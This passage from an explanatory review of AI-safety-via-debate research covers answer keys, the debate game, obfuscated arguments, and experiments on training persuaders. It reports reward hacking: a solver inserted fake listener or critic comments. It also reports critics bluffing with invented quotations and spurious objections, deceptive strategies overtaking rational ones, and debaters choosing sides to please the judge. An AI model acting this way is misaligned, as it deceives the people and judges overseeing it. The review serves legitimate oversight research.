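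An imperfect answer key might also be good enough, depending on how it is wrong. Suppose a key for yes-or-no questions is wrong on a random 20% of answers. A model with a 60% chance of being right then matches the key 56% of the time, so its average reward for sounding sure falls from 0.2 to 0.12. It should still sound sure when its chance of being right is above 50% and unsure when it is below, but it will learn this more slowly. Systematic errors are more harmful. If the key repeats a popular misconception, the model learns to assert it confidently. Human approval is an especially bad key because its errors are the wrong answers that people find convincing, and the model can learn to produce more of them.

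Without an answer key, a developer could use the model's consistency with itself as the training signal, as Kirchner and colleagues suggest. Band and colleagues used consistency to prepare their model for reinforcement learning. They sampled many passages on the same topic and had another model summarise them, with confidence that reflected how often each claim appeared. A claim that appears in nine passages out of ten is more likely to be true than one that appears once. But a model that has learned a myth may repeat it in all ten, and training on consistency would then teach it to state the myth with high confidence. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest using convincingness itself as the signal, which is more plausible when a second persuader argues the opposite side.

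Some answers can only be checked later. Nobody knows today whether a height limit will raise rents in a particular city over the next two years, but a developer could record a persuader's arguments and, once the rent figures are available, reward those that supported the correct answer. This would be slow, and it would be hard to tell how much of the change in rents was due to the limit, but it would cover many of the forecasts people use in political arguments.

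Waiting does not help with questions of value. A developer could still apply the reward to the factual claims in an argument on either side, using a fact-checker like Hackenburg and colleagues' to judge which are true. The persuader would gain reward whenever the listener believed a true claim and lose it whenever she believed a false one. It could still mislead her through its choice of true claims, because the reward would not be based on a right answer to the question she was deciding.

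## Training debaters against each other

Developers can train a persuader against an opponent even when they don't have the correct answers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue with each other in front of a listener, rewarding them only for winning. They hoped that each debater would expose the other's falsehoods, so that the best way to win would be to tell the truth convincingly. Later experiments partly support this hope, mostly on questions with known answers, but in some experiments the models also learned to win by bluffing.

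### The debate game

Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then the listener picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. The listener might be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, but her choice determines the reward whether or not she is right.

In Irving and colleagues' example, two debaters advise a listener on where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the listener's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The listener might have chosen Bali after two statements, Alaska after three, and Bali again after four. The debate ends when one side has nothing to add that would change her mind. A false claim, or a true one that leaves out something important, helps a debater only until the other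 side answers it.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, training might lead both debaters to tell the truth as persuasively as they can. This would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. Rewarding persuasion would then favour accuracy without any penalty for false claims.

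### What a perfect debate could settle

Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The listener can't count them all, but Alice also has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the listener can check herself.

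Irving and colleagues extend this reasoning to a large class of problems that computer scientists call PSPACE, which includes working out who wins a long board game under perfect play. A listener who can make only quick checks could settle any question in this class by hearing perfect debaters. With a lone advisor, the same listener could settle only questions in NP, whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies the right evidence. They present this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and human listeners are not algorithms.

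The result requires an opponent who can always find the flaw and a listener who judges the last step correctly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned both conditions, because lying may be no harder than telling the truth when a statement isn't easy to fact-check, and people may not be able to judge debaters who are much better than they are at persuasion and deception.

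### Arguments too tangled to refute

Bob can win the argument about primes because he knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a problem they called obfuscated arguments, which can arise when an honest debater lacks that kind of knowledge.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion against Bob with a 500-step argument, and neither debater can find the error. Each step looks 99.8% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 500 are right is only about 37% (0.998⁵⁰⁰), but Bob has no particular step to attack. If the listener sides with Alice whenever Bob can't name an error, the listener will accept false conclusions when the arguments for them are tangled enough. But if the listener sides with Bob in these cases, the listener will also reject long arguments that are sound.

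Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to reduce this problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a recursive protocol and as theoretical work. In a recursive debate, the debaters split a disputed claim into smaller claims and argue about those. The experiments below all used simpler forms of debate. Several also limited debaters to 100 or 150 words a turn, which leaves little room for a tangled argument, so they provide little evidence of how often the problem would arise in practice.

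### Win rate and listener accuracy

A debater's *win rate* is how often the listener chooses its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so researchers have two debaters argue each question twice, swapping sides, and average the results. *Listener accuracy* is how often the listener chooses the correct answer when two copies of the same debater argue.

Training can raise a debater's win rate without changing the listener's accuracy. Suppose that when two copies of an untrained debater argue, the listener picks the correct answer 70% of the time. Training then teaches a debater a confident style that impresses the listener whichever answer it defends. Against the untrained debater, it wins 83% of the time when defending the correct answer and 47% when defending the wrong one, for an overall win rate of 65%. But when two copies of the trained debater argue, the style's effect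 cancels out because both use it, and the listener still picks the correct answer 70% of the time.

Another debater might learn to find better evidence, which helps only when its answer is correct. It might beat the untrained debater 85% of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 30% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. Its average win rate would be only 57.5%, but a listener who heard two copies of it argue would be right 85% of the time. A developer without an answer key who compared only win rates would choose the debater with the confident style.

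### Debates about a story the listener has not read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) measured both quantities on QuALITY, a set of reading questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the listener could not. Over three rounds, one debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. They could quote from the story, and a tool marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the text.

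Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive mainly through best-of-*k* selection, in which GPT-4-Turbo chose among up to 32 drafts. For comparison, they had a lone advisor (called a "consultant" in papers on debate) argue for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time.

| Listener | Accuracy with no help | With a lone advisor | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
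| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In tests with model listeners, more persuasive debaters made listeners more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisors made them less accurate. Debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and the difference grew as they became more persuasive.

The verified quotations were important to this result. Listeners were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Listeners were most accurate when debaters could only quote. The debaters' own words therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. A debate about immigration or diet would need an equivalent, such as links to sources the listener trusts.

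The models' earlier training may also have exaggerated the advantage of defending a correct answer. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong one. They reduced this by adjusting the prompts and choosing plausible wrong answers, but they say debate may work less well with deceptive models.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate copies of itself about the same kind of story, rather than only selecting drafts. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches and continued the debate to the end from each. Training favoured the speech that left the listener more confident in the debater's answer. They trained a lone advisor in a similar way.

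Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgements and used it as the listener. Before this fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone advisor 72% of the time, although the advisor was right only half the time.

Debate training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and listener accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The lone advisor also persuaded the listener more often, 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the listener became no more accurate. By the end of training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. The advisor seemed to quote less, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first.

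The debaters' skill also carried over to a new listener. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the listener with an ordinary GPT-4o, the win rates of different versions of the debater correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under the original listener. For the advisor, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that it had partly learned what worked on one particular listener.

These results support debate training, but not the reason Irving and colleagues gave for it. The listener was as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side can answer the other, as after two-round debates. Averaged over all stages of training, the listener was right 68% of the time with one advisor, 75% after reading separate cases from two advisors on opposite sides, and 77% after a debate. Hearing both sides therefore accounts for seven of the nine percentage points between a lone advisor and a debate,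 and refutation could account for at most the other two.

### Evolving strategies to win or to inform

If debate makes persuasion favour the truth, a reward for winning should work about as well as a reward for informing the listener. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards. The listener was also a language model, and again only the debaters had the story.

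The researchers improved the debaters' prompts instead of their weights. They started with 35 strategies in seven families, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they held a tournament, discarded the lower-scoring half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. They scored strategies on beating their opponents in one version of the experiment, and in the other they scored pairs of strategies on whether the debate between them led the listener to the correct answer.

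Listeners were at least as accurate on new questions with strategies evolved to win as with strategies evolved for truth. The gap between accuracy on the training questions and on new ones was also up to 13.94% smaller with the strategies evolved to win. Reedi and colleagues think that rewarding truth encourages strategies that fit the training questions too closely, while competing against an opponent requires arguments that work more widely.

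A strategy that did badly on both sets of questions would also have a small gap, so a small gap doesn't show high accuracy. The question sets were also small, with 3 to 100 questions. In one run with ten questions, where a single answer changes accuracy by ten points, strategies' tournament ratings correlated at 0.89 with listener accuracy. But that figure covers all the families, including one that the researchers had bred to argue badly. Including very weak strategies would produce a strong correlation even if ratings barely tracked accuracy among the good ones.

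Less reassuringly, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations of a run that Reedi and colleagues plot in full. Rational strategies had led for much of the tournament.

### Listeners who already have opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject listeners already had views about, COVID-19, rather than on a story they had never read. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics as listeners. One copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it. Both cited sources that the researchers had given them, and the listener could question them after each round.

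Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after sessions with a lone advisor. The advantage of debate was clear for people with mainstream views, who ended at 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with an advisor. Sceptics ended at 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with an advisor, a difference that could be due to chance.

The advisor was more convincing when it was right, but this didn't make listeners more accurate. When listeners started with the wrong answer and the advisor argued for the correct one, they changed their minds 75% of the time. In the reverse case, they did so 51% of the time. But listeners had started with the correct answer in 140 of the 223 sessions in which the advisor disagreed with them. The advisor therefore had more chances to mislead listeners than to correct them, and the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out.

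Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments removed the debaters' access to documents that the listener lacked, leaving them with only their greater knowledge. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers recruited 507 people across five conditions, and about half held a false general belief about their topic at the start.

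Among people who read a debate and judged the same question alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, matching 38 and 53 people out of 92. With a lone advisor, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but part of it may not reflect learning, because accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. Combining the answers of several people who had read the debate, weighted by their confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

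Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to AI listeners, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some models that the researchers had prompted to hold particular beliefs improved, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The paper's title is a little too sweeping about AI models, but its warning still applies to training, where a model usually plays the listener because human judgements are expensive. A debater trained to persuade Gemma would be rewarded for a wrong answer about half the time.

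*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In experiments on programming problems and visual puzzles, debate helped when the critic was better than the listener at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The listener's overall capability did not predict whether debate would help. But Claude Opus 4.5 presumably knows much more than Gemma, so a gap in knowledge can't be enough. Whether debate helps also depends on how the listener verifies what it reads, and a small model may fail to check.

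### Reinforcement learning with a critic

The largest training experiment comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash as both solver and critic. The solver answered a competition mathematics problem, and the critic argued that the solution was wrong. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times on whether the solver's answer was correct.

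The solver's reward was its share of the votes, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. The listener saw everything except the debaters' private reasoning, so the debaters' advantage was skill. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy.

A comparison solver trained without a critic earned more and more reward while its accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking. It learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the listener or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%.

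The solver trained with a critic did not develop this habit. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This stability is more useful than the gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic behaved less well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the listener favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words, and they think that without a limit of this kind, debaters trained this way will usually learn to exploit the listener. A prompt telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because training rewarded it for winning. The critic learned to point out steps the solver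 had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

When the researchers weakened the listener by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger listener, although those replies relied on capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver also became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In these experiments, lies were easy to refute only when the listener was fairly capable or the solver could reply.

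Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the listener of the truth, whether by defending a solution or attacking it. This required the answer key, as do the rewards in prover-verifier games. The critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to label solutions accurately when rewarded just for judging them right or wrong, so its difficulty was in convincing this listener, perhaps because the listener rarely changed its judgments or was inconsistent.

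### Arguing without an opponent

Irving and colleagues intended debate to be used during training. Afterward, the model could answer without an opponent, which is how most people use chatbots. Whether it stays accurate then depends partly on who chose which side it argued during training.

In Irving and colleagues' version, each debater picks its own answer, so being right is one way to win. Kenton and colleagues' solver also picked its own answer, and it wrote each solution before seeing any critique. Its accuracy is therefore that of a model answering alone, which makes this the best evidence that the benefit of training against an opponent can last without one. But the measure covers only final answers, so a solution with a false step and a correct result counts as correct. The same model also learned to act as the critic, and nobody tested what it would tell a person who asked it to criticise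 a sound proof.

In Khan's and Arnesen's experiments, the researchers assigned each debater a side. A model trained this way defends the wrong answer in half its debates and earns the same reward for winning those as for winning the others, so this training does nothing to make it less persuasive when a user later asks it to defend something false.

An opponent can also correct the listener's belief while the debater's speech stays one-sided. In the earlier food-additive example, an opponent who cited the six omitted studies would bring the listener back from 94% to the correct 20%, but the listener would stay at 94% if she heard only the debater's speech. Debate training doesn't penalise an omission much if the opponent supplies what was left out.

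A truthful model might still have some advantage if models argue better for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. The researchers treated an answer as a model's belief if it stayed the same when they repeated and reworded the question. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, then debated with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The judge saw the same questions as the debaters, and no information was hidden from it.

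The models persuaded Haiku more often when they argued for their own beliefs, whether they were debating or arguing alone. But Haiku might already have shared those beliefs, since models trained on similar text often agree about moral questions, and a listener is easier to persuade of what it already thinks. When another model compared arguments side by side, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's beliefs, particularly for clarity and relevance. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the listener seemed likely to favor, based on a description of the listener, even if it went against their own beliefs.

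On questions of fact, Rahman and colleagues' lone advisor was more persuasive when it was right, even without debate training. This advantage may shrink as models become more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI persuaders were more persuasive than human ones overall, but arguing for the truth helped them less.

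A more direct test could use Arnesen and colleagues' two trained models. Each would argue alone, for correct and incorrect answers, to people who had not read the story. Researchers could then check every claim against the text to see whether the debater still quotes evidence when no one is there to contradict it.
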